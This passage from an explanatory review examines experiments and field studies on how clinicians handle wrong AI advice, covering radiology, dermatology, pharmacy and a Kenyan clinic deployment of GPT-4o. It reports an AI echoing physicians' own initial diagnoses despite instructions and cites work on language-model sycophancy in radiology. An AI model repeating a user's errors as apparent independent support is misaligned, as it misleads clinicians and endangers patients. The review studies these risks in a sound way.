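Drawing a path through a maze has a similar limitation. If the path crosses a wall, the reader can tell that this route fails, but not whether there is another way out. Fok also describes a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so a useful explanation would have to include all three paths. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result.

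The equivalent for the thrombosis case would be a list of all the woman's medicines, with the result of checking each one against enoxaparin. The doctor could then question the entry for ibuprofen, which would read "not checked" if the AI had failed to assess the drug and might read "no concern" if it had assessed it wrongly.

Such a list can get long. A patient who takes eight medicines would need eight lines for the new drug, and another 28 if the software also compared the eight with one another. Doctors may stop reading if nearly every line shows no problem. The list also can't include a painkiller that the patient buys without a prescription if nobody has recorded it.

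### Splitting the advice into parts

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested one way of showing the parts of the advice separately, which might make checking easier, although the task was not medical. The 240 participants were adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not work in the trade. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

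A language model, GPT-5.1, gave an overall verdict on each car's price, and this verdict was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. Half of each group also saw written explanations. In this table, d′ and c are calculated from the two percentages.

| | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | d′ | c |
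|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Splitting the advice made participants more willing to accept it, whether it was right (p = 0.004) or wrong (p = 0.040). It didn't help them tell the two apart, as the nearly identical values of d′ show. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by a similar amount, but their effect on wrong advice could easily be due to chance.

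The effect of splitting the advice came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. When participants saw the separate verdicts for these cars, they accepted right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but it was worthless as evidence here because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, disagreement between the parts might be a useful warning. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it, because participants received no feedback on their answers.

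These results fit the argument about the effort of checking. Participants who saw the separate verdicts learned more about the AI's opinion but got no new evidence about the car, so checking was no easier. By contrast, a heat map shown with a text explanation may have helped in the chest X-ray experiment because it showed readers where on the image to check the text.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to a treatment plan. A doctor can keep a drug and correct its dose, but participants could not keep one verdict on a car and correct the other, because both answered the same question. Putting the dose on its own line might help a doctor notice it, but three correct lines above it might also reassure the doctor, much as agreeing verdicts reassured participants. An experiment could test this by showing doctors the same plan, with the same reasons, either as one paragraph or as separate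 components.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to withhold the advice until the clinician has made an initial decision. If the advice differs from that decision, the clinician has a reason to check. Most experiments on reliance already collect an initial decision, but they do so to measure the AI's influence. If deciding first also makes clinicians more resistant to advice, those experiments may underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice that they see before deciding.

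*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 kinds of finding. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The study used errors the AI had actually made, and took the correct answers from the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

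The clearest comparison is for findings on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was wrong about these, accuracy was 62% for participants who saw its assessment immediately and 66% for those who had to decide before seeing it. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% and 94%, respectively. The four-point difference with wrong advice has a margin of error of about nine points, so the study can't establish that deciding first helps.

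Radiologists who decided first also made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI's assessment. They avoided some of its errors but ignored many chances to correct their own, even though the AI was more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in earlier research with lay people. Measures that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced their reliance on both wrong and right predictions.

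Seeing the AI's assessment at once had less effect on agreement with the AI for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed with it 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% of the time if they decided first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. One possible reason is that radiologists in both groups examined the urgent findings more carefully. Deciding first did not noticeably slow the radiologists, who averaged just over three minutes per X-ray either way.

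Wrong AI advice can still mislead clinicians who give their own answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's heat map and verdict. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 when it was right. The study had no group that saw the AI's feedback from the start, so we can't tell whether deciding first made the drop smaller.

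The largest trial to test the order of advice with doctors gives even less information about errors. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) randomized 70 American physicians to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The system also listed where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

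| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The score without AI comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so they may have improved partly because they reconsidered the case.

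The trial had no planted errors, and Everett and colleagues don't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first may have done better simply because they followed good advice more closely. In the 146 cases where physicians saw the AI's opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 and rose in 52. The 12 declines are the nearest evidence on harm. Wrong advice may have caused some of them, but the results don't show how many.

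In one exchange in the trial, the AI made an error that was easy to check against the vignette. It described the patient as having a fever, and a physician pointed out that the vignette didn't say so. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for a fever, and the AI's reply acknowledged the mistake.

Having physicians decide first created a different problem, because they entered their answers into the system together with the case. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases where the physician had answered first with 29 where the AI had. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 14 of the physician-first cases, but in only one of the AI-first cases. The AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but those answers still seem to have influenced its list. A physician who has made a mistake could therefore see the AI repeat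 it and take the repetition as independent support.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of the same loop and proposes, as an idea to test, recording the clinician's and the model's judgments before either is shown the other's. The software could generate its advice from the record alone, save it, and reveal it once the doctor has entered a plan. This would keep the AI's advice independent of the doctor's plan, although the doctor and the AI could both still miss the ibuprofen.

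### Showing how certain the AI is

A display can also show which advice most needs checking. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 American pharmacists. They compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image and decided whether the bottle contained the right drug.

Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. Half the pharmacists saw marks that showed whether, according to the AI, the pill's imprint, color, shape and scoring matched the prescription. The others also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its prediction. The AI approved two bottles that contained the wrong drug and rejected 16 that contained the right one.

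| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | Marks only | Marks and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly approved the bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rightly rejected the bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approved the bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI wrongly rejected the bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures without AI are for all bottles with the right or the wrong drug.

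A difference of two correct decisions is far too small to support Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing probabilities protected pharmacists from approving the wrong drug. Each group had 15 pharmacists and only two bottles tested this, so the percentages correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The pharmacists who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's correct approvals, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% compared with 94.2%).

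Checking was very easy in this task and took only seconds, because the correct pill was on the screen, but each pharmacist had to do it a hundred times. Pharmacists let through 12 of the 60 wrong bottles that the AI had approved. They missed about the same share without AI, so the wrong advice may not have caused these errors.

The probabilities also concerned only one question, which pill it was. In a treatment plan, a single probability for the whole plan could make it hard to see that the dose is doubtful when the diagnosis is nearly certain. Separate probabilities for the diagnosis, drug and dose could show a busy doctor which part is most likely to be wrong, if the AI is less certain when it makes mistakes. They would not help with the ibuprofen, which the plan doesn't mention.

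## Whether experience and training protect clinicians

The same AI explanation can help one doctor spot an error and lead another to accept it. Suppose the AI explains that 70 mg of enoxaparin twice a day is right because the woman's kidney impairment is moderate. A kidney specialist would know that a clearance of 24 mL/min counts as severe impairment, and would distrust the dose. A new resident might learn the rule about moderate impairment from the explanation and therefore accept the dose.

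In the intensive care simulation, the only two doctors whom the nurse persuaded to accept an unsafe dose were junior, which is weak evidence that experience protects clinicians. Larger experiments, mostly using medical images, have compared readers with different levels of expertise, and their results differ on how much expertise protects them.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The largest drop among specialists comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), one of the studies Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI's suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

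| Correct ratings | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Most experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got between six and seven of the 12 mammograms wrong, compared with nearly ten for the least experienced.

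These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. The most experienced may have done better with wrong suggestions because they resisted them, or because they found those mammograms easier to read. The 27 radiologists were divided into three levels of experience, so each percentage comes from only a few people.

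Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using a short case description and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told participants that it came either from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight proposed diagnoses, chosen at random for each participant, were wrong.

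Accuracy was 40.1 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 37.5 points higher among the other physicians. The study also reports how many participants were right despite both pieces of wrong advice and how many were wrong both times. The other figures in this table follow from those results.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
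| Right despite both pieces of wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Right despite one of them | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Wrong both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| **Accuracy with wrong advice** | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| **Accuracy with right advice** | 90.5% | 75.3% |

The radiologists were more accurate than the others with both right and wrong advice, but the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of advice was as large for them as for the others. As with the mammograms, nobody worked without advice, so part of that difference may be because right advice helped, not because wrong advice did harm.

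Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible" and suggest that some individuals are consistently easier to mislead. But each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so chance alone would put many in this group. If every radiologist had the same 50.4% chance of answering correctly each time, 24.6% would be wrong both times, close to the 27.5% observed. For the other physicians, 38.7% would be wrong both times by chance, and 41.7% were. This may be why neither years of experience nor any other characteristic the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

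The radiologists were better at recognizing wrong advice than at reaching the right diagnosis despite it. On average, they rated the quality of wrong advice 1.0 point lower than that of right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. But when the advice was wrong, the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis about half the time. A doctor may sense that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit without knowing the right one.

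Radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Their skepticism therefore wouldn't protect them from the AI's mistakes, even if it showed up in a hospital's survey.

### Skin images for lay people and physicians

The dermatology study seems to show the strongest protection, since wrong advice misled lay people but did not change physicians' accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues give the detailed results in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), and later published the study in a journal as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026).

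In the first part, 623 lay people looked at 12 skin images and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a text explanation. An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and asked it for reasons, so its explanations supported the wrong diagnosis whenever the classifier was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

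Without AI, the lay participants were right 69.7% of the time.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The persuasion view predicts this pattern. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but text significantly widened the gap between right and wrong predictions (p = 0.032). The quality of the text seems to have mattered little. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation poor, lay people still gained more from text than from heat maps or similar images.

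The second part involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. They had the much harder task of looking at a skin image and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and 33.0% of the time with it.

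| | Gain in physicians' accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 |
| With heat map | 21.6 |
| With similar images | 21.0 |
| With text explanation | 17.7 |

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, that clinicians performed best with the AI's prediction alone. They did in this sample, but the 8.1-point advantage over text explanations has a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 20.7, so text may have been considerably worse than no explanation or slightly better. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever display they saw.

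### How much accuracy there was to lose

Xu says in the report by Zewe that the physicians were resilient because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible in general but fits these results poorly, because the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong.

Wrong advice can only lower accuracy if people were right to begin with. If nobody who starts with a wrong answer reaches the right one after seeing wrong advice, then:

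fall in accuracy = unaided accuracy × share of right answers abandoned

Suppose two groups each abandon half their right answers when the AI is wrong. A group that is 80% accurate without the AI would lose 40 percentage points, while a group that is 11.5% accurate would lose fewer than six. The second group would look far more resilient, even though both abandoned right answers at the same rate.

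The study also produced very few informative decisions. Only the physicians assigned to decide before seeing the AI's diagnosis recorded an initial one of their own. If they made up half of the 153 physicians, they saw about 190 wrong predictions. At an accuracy of 11.5%, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of these cases, or five or six for each type of display. That is too few to establish whether physicians keep their right answers, let alone whether explanations affect this.

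In the other cases, physicians who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their score, so accuracy can stay the same even if people follow a lot of wrong advice.

The physicians also left much of the AI's correct advice unused. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so they could have scored about 80% by always copying it, but their first diagnosis was right only 33.0% of the time. They often added the AI's suggestion further down their list, and the share of lists that included the right diagnosis rose from 16.1% to 59.6%. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants to keep several possibilities open, but it suggests that the physicians tended to put their own diagnosis first whether the AI was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, they may have been reluctant to accept advice (a higher c) and not especially good at telling right advice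 from wrong (a lower d′).

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites this experiment as evidence that deference to AI depends on the user and the task. The experiment can't separate the effect of the user from the effect of the task, because the lay people and the physicians had different tasks. Xu and colleagues recognized this and also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

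The students seemed to rely on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues classify people as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. After adjusting for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. In its account of the study, Columbia University concludes that resilience grew with clinical experience.

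However, a person can meet this definition without following the AI. If a physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice, ignored the AI, and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each, they would have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong. People who know less are more likely to get these cases wrong whatever they think of the AI, so some of the difference between students and physicians may reflect knowledge rather than deference. The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential users did worst without AI. Counting how often people switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure deference better.

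Wrong advice can have a measurable effect even when unaided accuracy is low. The medical students who read misleading explanations were mostly guessing among listed options, and the explanations still lowered their scores. Physicians who have to type in a diagnosis, by contrast, gain almost nothing from guessing.

Text explanations may have helped the physicians recognize when they were likely to be wrong, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (r = 0.08). With text, the correlation was 0.49, a significant difference (p = 0.018). For lay people, however, text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

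### A trial in which everyone had training

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested whether errors planted in AI advice would mislead 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received advice without errors. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three cases.

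According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group given planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence that 20 hours of training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Suppose planted errors lowered the trained physicians' scores from 85% to 75%. The effect of the training depends on how far the same errors would have lowered untrained physicians' scores from 85%. A fall to 60% would mean the training prevented more than half the harm, and a fall to 75% would mean it had no effect. A fall to only 80% would mean the training made the harm worse, perhaps because it encouraged physicians to consult ChatGPT more or to trust it more.

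To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then randomly assign the physicians within each group to get right or wrong advice. Comparing the Pakistani physicians with untrained physicians in another study would not work, because the cases, the errors and the physicians would all differ.

Part of the difference between the two groups in the trial may also be help from the error-free advice, since no group worked without ChatGPT. But an average over all six cases understates the difference in the three that had errors. If the groups differed by 10 points overall and did equally well on the other three cases, they differed by 20 points on the cases with errors. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the difference among those who did consult it would be about 29 points.

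Much would also depend on what a course teaches. A general warning that language models make mistakes might only make physicians reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If physicians who had seen errors also did worse than the comparison group on the flawed group's three cases with correct advice, they had probably become suspicious of ChatGPT in general.

Gaube and colleagues suggest more specific training, in which clinicians practice on selected cases that show where a particular system does well and where it fails. For an AI that ignores kidney function when it calculates doses, the cases would include several patients with poor kidney function. Doctors would then know which part of the advice to check and could accept the rest more quickly. The researchers propose this training as a question for further study and did not test it.

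### Which errors experience reveals

Experience should help most with errors that experienced clinicians can see. In the chest X-ray experiment, both groups did fairly well on one case even when the advice was wrong. They did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice on two other cases, in which the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers often miss abnormalities in these places, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that wrong advice is especially dangerous there because doctors who don't know about the problem see no reason to look again.

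Similarly, on the dermatology images, the AI tended to outperform people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when the images had unusual features. The unsafe doses that most doctors stopped in the intensive care simulation were also extreme. These results are compatible with the large drop among experienced radiologists if the wrong ratings in the mammography experiment were believable, because experience is less help in spotting a believable error.

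Experience might even make some errors harder to notice. The AI's enoxaparin dose looks familiar to doctors who prescribe the drug often, while a student who has never prescribed it might look up the dose and find the kidney threshold. No experiment has tested this with enoxaparin, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the most senior doctor is always best at catching a wrong dose.

The question is harder for a plan with several components, because the same person can be an expert on one and a novice on another. A radiologist could confirm the clot on an ultrasound scan but have little idea of the right dose. A pharmacist would probably catch the dose and the ibuprofen but could not judge the scan. The experiments on mammograms, X-rays and skin images each asked for a judgment about one image, so specialty or years of practice was a reasonable measure of expertise. In a study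 of partly wrong plans, researchers would do better to ask how often each doctor makes each kind of decision.

### Trust from earlier correct advice

The mammography experiment also began differently from the others. The radiologists saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, while the chest X-rays came in random order, so some participants met an error almost immediately. Overall, about the same share of the advice was wrong, 24% for the mammograms and 25% for the X-rays. A good first impression of the AI may explain part of the large drop among radiologists who read the mammograms, but the two tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

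A clinician who gives in to a wrong suggestion after ten right ones is not necessarily careless. For someone with no prior opinion of the AI, a standard rule for estimating a probability from a short record puts the chance that the next suggestion is right at 11/12, or 92%. The AI was actually right on 70% of the remaining 40 mammograms.

Consider a radiologist who is 80% sure of the right rating, with only one other rating possible, and sees the AI suggest the other one. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the radiologist should have afterwards:

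| Confidence in the right rating before the suggestion | If the reader assumes the AI is right 70% of the time | If the reader assumes the AI is right 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 27% |
| 95% | 89% | 63% |

The radiologist who is 80% sure keeps the right rating in the first situation but abandons it in the second, while one who is 95% sure keeps it in both. If experience makes people more certain when they are right, it would protect them in the same way, but less so the more they trusted the AI. A very experienced radiologist who strongly trusts the AI could then do worse than a less experienced one who doubts it.

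Seeing the AI fail may not reliably reduce this trust. Vinas and colleagues (2026) showed 223 physicians patient outcomes that contradicted an AI, and the physicians still rated the AI as reliable. These ratings don't establish that the physicians would have followed the AI's next wrong advice, since ratings and reliance can differ. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated AI advice lower but relied on it just as much.

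Doctors also can't reliably judge advice by the patient's outcome. Some patients bleed on the correct dose of enoxaparin, and many given twice that dose don't bleed. A doctor who accepts the AI's dose of 70 mg every 12 hours and sees the woman recover may count the case as another success for the AI.

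## Whether results with planted errors hold in real care

Researchers who plant an error already know the right answer, whereas doctors in ordinary practice seldom learn that an AI's dose was wrong. Planting errors also lets researchers study rare ones without giving any patient the wrong dose. If an AI doubled the enoxaparin dose once in 2,000 prescriptions, a hospital would need about 200,000 prescriptions to collect 100 examples, while 100 doctors could each read the same vignette containing that error within a week.

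The main objection is that test conditions differ from real care. In many experiments, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, and some errors were extreme. Participants often know that the AI can make mistakes and may look out for them. They face no consequences for a wrong answer, and they have no pharmacist, nurse or colleague who might question it.

Tests with planted errors differ from real care in ways that can bias the results in different directions. Frequent, crude or expected errors probably make clinicians look better at catching errors than they are. Having no patient at risk may make them look worse, because they have less reason to check. Leaving out the pharmacist doesn't change how often a doctor accepts a wrong dose, but it means the test can't measure how many wrong doses a pharmacist would stop. Researchers therefore can't adjust test results by a fixed amount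 to estimate what would happen in real care.

More realistic materials, such as the simulated ward or the real requests for specialist advice that Wu and colleagues used, solve part of the problem. But only studies of real care can show what clinicians do when a patient depends on the decision.

### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They studied 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private social enterprise. Most patients there see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently.

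While writing up a patient's notes, a clinical officer could click a button to send them, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The fullest type of response was several paragraphs long and covered possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the examination. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Doctors later reviewed 1,469 consultations from a random sample of those with the fullest type of response.

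| | Encounters | Share of all 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| AI response contained a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Clinician appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully | 25 | 1.7% |
| Clinician appeared to adopt it partly | 42 | 2.9% |
| Clinician did not act on it | 48 | 3.3% |

The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 responses as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Those 67 cases were about 4.6% of the 1,469 encounters reviewed.

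Most of the harmful advice was only partly wrong. The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses followed local guidelines completely or mostly, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses did too. The most common problems were recommending an unsuitable medicine (54 responses) and omitting a critical possible diagnosis (37). Only six responses had an incorrect or unsafe dose.

The 30 reviewers were Kenyan doctors who had attended a half-day workshop and scored practice records against answers agreed by four physicians. They compared the clinician's first notes, the AI's first response and the final notes for each encounter, and could consult the health ministry's guidelines. A response counted as potentially harmful if it contained, for example, a wrong diagnosis, an unsuitable drug or dose, or an inappropriate test, or left out a critical diagnosis.

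The reviewers attributed a change in the notes to the AI only if the change matched something specific in the AI's response and differed from what the clinician had first written. Penda's quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose clinicians had received harmful advice, and found no resulting harm.

This design avoids several objections to planted errors because the AI made the errors itself, real patients were at risk, and the clinicians weren't looking for planted mistakes. But it lacks the two main advantages of an experiment: a right answer fixed in advance and a comparison group.

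### What the reviewers could not see

Clinical notes don't show what a clinician was thinking. A clinical officer might have already decided on an antibiotic but not yet typed it when the AI recommended the same one. The reviewers would then have attributed the prescription to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge that clinicians may have used the tool more often for difficult patients. The notes may also differ from what the patient received, for instance if a pharmacist changed the prescription.

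The number of harmful responses is uncertain too. A second doctor reviewed only 10% of the cases, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The researchers later audited these concerns and found that many were matters of judgment. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit of the same version of the tool, in which Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe responses. One case had too little documentation to assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in the other 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, so the rate of harmful advice depends heavily on who judges it.

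Endorsements also make the meaning of "adopted" less clear. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unsuitable antibiotic, the AI approves it, and the clinician changes nothing. The final notes then reflect the harmful advice, although the clinician made the mistake first. The reviewers' rule for attributing changes to the AI would exclude this case. But the figure of 67 comes from a separate question about whether the final notes reflected the harmful advice, so it may include some errors that the AI failed to correct but did not cause.

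The same problem affects the study's most striking comparison. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice. The 22% matches the 118 encounters in which the AI's advice reduced a risk, out of the 547 in which the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern. To reduce such a risk, the clinician had to change the plan, and clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all encounters. Clinicians who left their notes unchanged were counted as ignoring advice that corrected them, but may have been counted as following advice that endorsed what they had written. Reluctance to rewrite the notes could therefore explain part of the gap. In absolute numbers, the AI's advice reduced a risk more often (118 encounters) than clinicians followed harmful advice (67).

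*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the study as evidence that high average performance can hide rare harm. The study shows that a 99% rating for following guidelines can coexist with harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. It's less clear how much harm reached patients. Even if the quality team's checks missed nothing, finding no injuries in 67 cases is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 4%. The checks also depended on what the records contained. In Penda's later study, staff had follow-up results for fewer than 40% of patients.

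### From a test result to expected harm

A planted-error experiment measures how often clinicians follow wrong advice. To estimate how much harm a system would do in use, a hospital needs two more numbers:

expected harm per encounter = rate of wrong advice × share followed × average severity

The rate of harmful advice has to come from a review of the system's real output, because researchers choose the error rate in an experiment. The share of followed harmful advice that leads to an injury can come from a panel's ratings or from patient follow-up. In the Kenyan clinics, the tool gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians at least partly followed it in 58% of those, or 4.6% of encounters overall. Across all 36,670 consultations with the tool, that would be about 1,700 encounters in three months, assuming that its other types of response were equally risky. If up to 4% of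 these led to an injury, between zero and about 70 patients could have been injured.

The share of wrong advice that clinicians follow varies widely between studies. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 35% of the time. In the simulated ward, doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations. At the Kenyan rate of harmful advice, these shares would mean that clinicians follow harmful advice in 2.8% and 1.3% of encounters, instead of 4.6%. The studies differ in their clinicians, their errors and what they count as following advice, so a hospital should use a test that resembles its own system and staff.

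The share should also exclude mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway. If the AI's influence in Nairobi matched the uncertain 17-point estimate from the simulated primary care trial, the AI would have caused harmful decisions in about 1.3% of encounters.

A system that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if clinicians are less likely to notice them. Suppose one system sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of enoxaparin, and another sometimes recommends the usual dose for a patient with very poor kidney function. The numbers in this table are invented.

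| Per 10,000 plans | Tenfold doses | Usual dose despite poor kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses recommended | 500 | 200 |
| Share that doctors follow | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong doses followed | 50 | 120 |
| Severity weight for each | 9 | 6 |
| **Expected harm** | 450 | 720 |

The second system makes 60% fewer errors than the first, and each one is less severe, but it causes 60% more harm in total. A hospital that compared only accuracy would therefore choose the more harmful system. The second system would do less harm than the first only if it made fewer than 125 errors per 10,000 plans.

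Researchers should do this calculation separately for each kind of error and add up the results. Suppose half of a system's errors are severe, with a weight of 10, and doctors follow 10% of them. The other half are mild, with a weight of 1, and doctors follow 90% of them. The expected harm per error is 0.5 × 10% × 10 + 0.5 × 90% × 1, or 0.95. Multiplying the average share followed (50%) by the average severity (5.5) would give 2.75, almost three times the correct figure, because doctors catch most of the severe errors. If doctors missed severe errors more often than mild ones, multiplying the averages would understate the harm.

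The calculation also treats the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow as fixed. If clinicians check less when a system is usually right, the calculation will overstate the benefit of making the AI more accurate.

### Trials in live care

The two large randomized trials from Kenya provide little evidence of how much harm wrong advice causes, although randomized trials could measure this. Both tested a later version of Penda's tool that checks the notes automatically as the clinician works. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge.

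Korom and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool and compared nearly 40,000 patient visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

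This study's best evidence about wrong advice comes from visits where the tool gave a green mark. When its last check of the treatment was green, the physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits, and the figure for diagnosis was 20.5%. A green mark on a flawed plan resembles the thrombosis plan's failure to mention ibuprofen. But pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a treatment was wrong (a kappa of 0.22), so many of these errors may be disputable.

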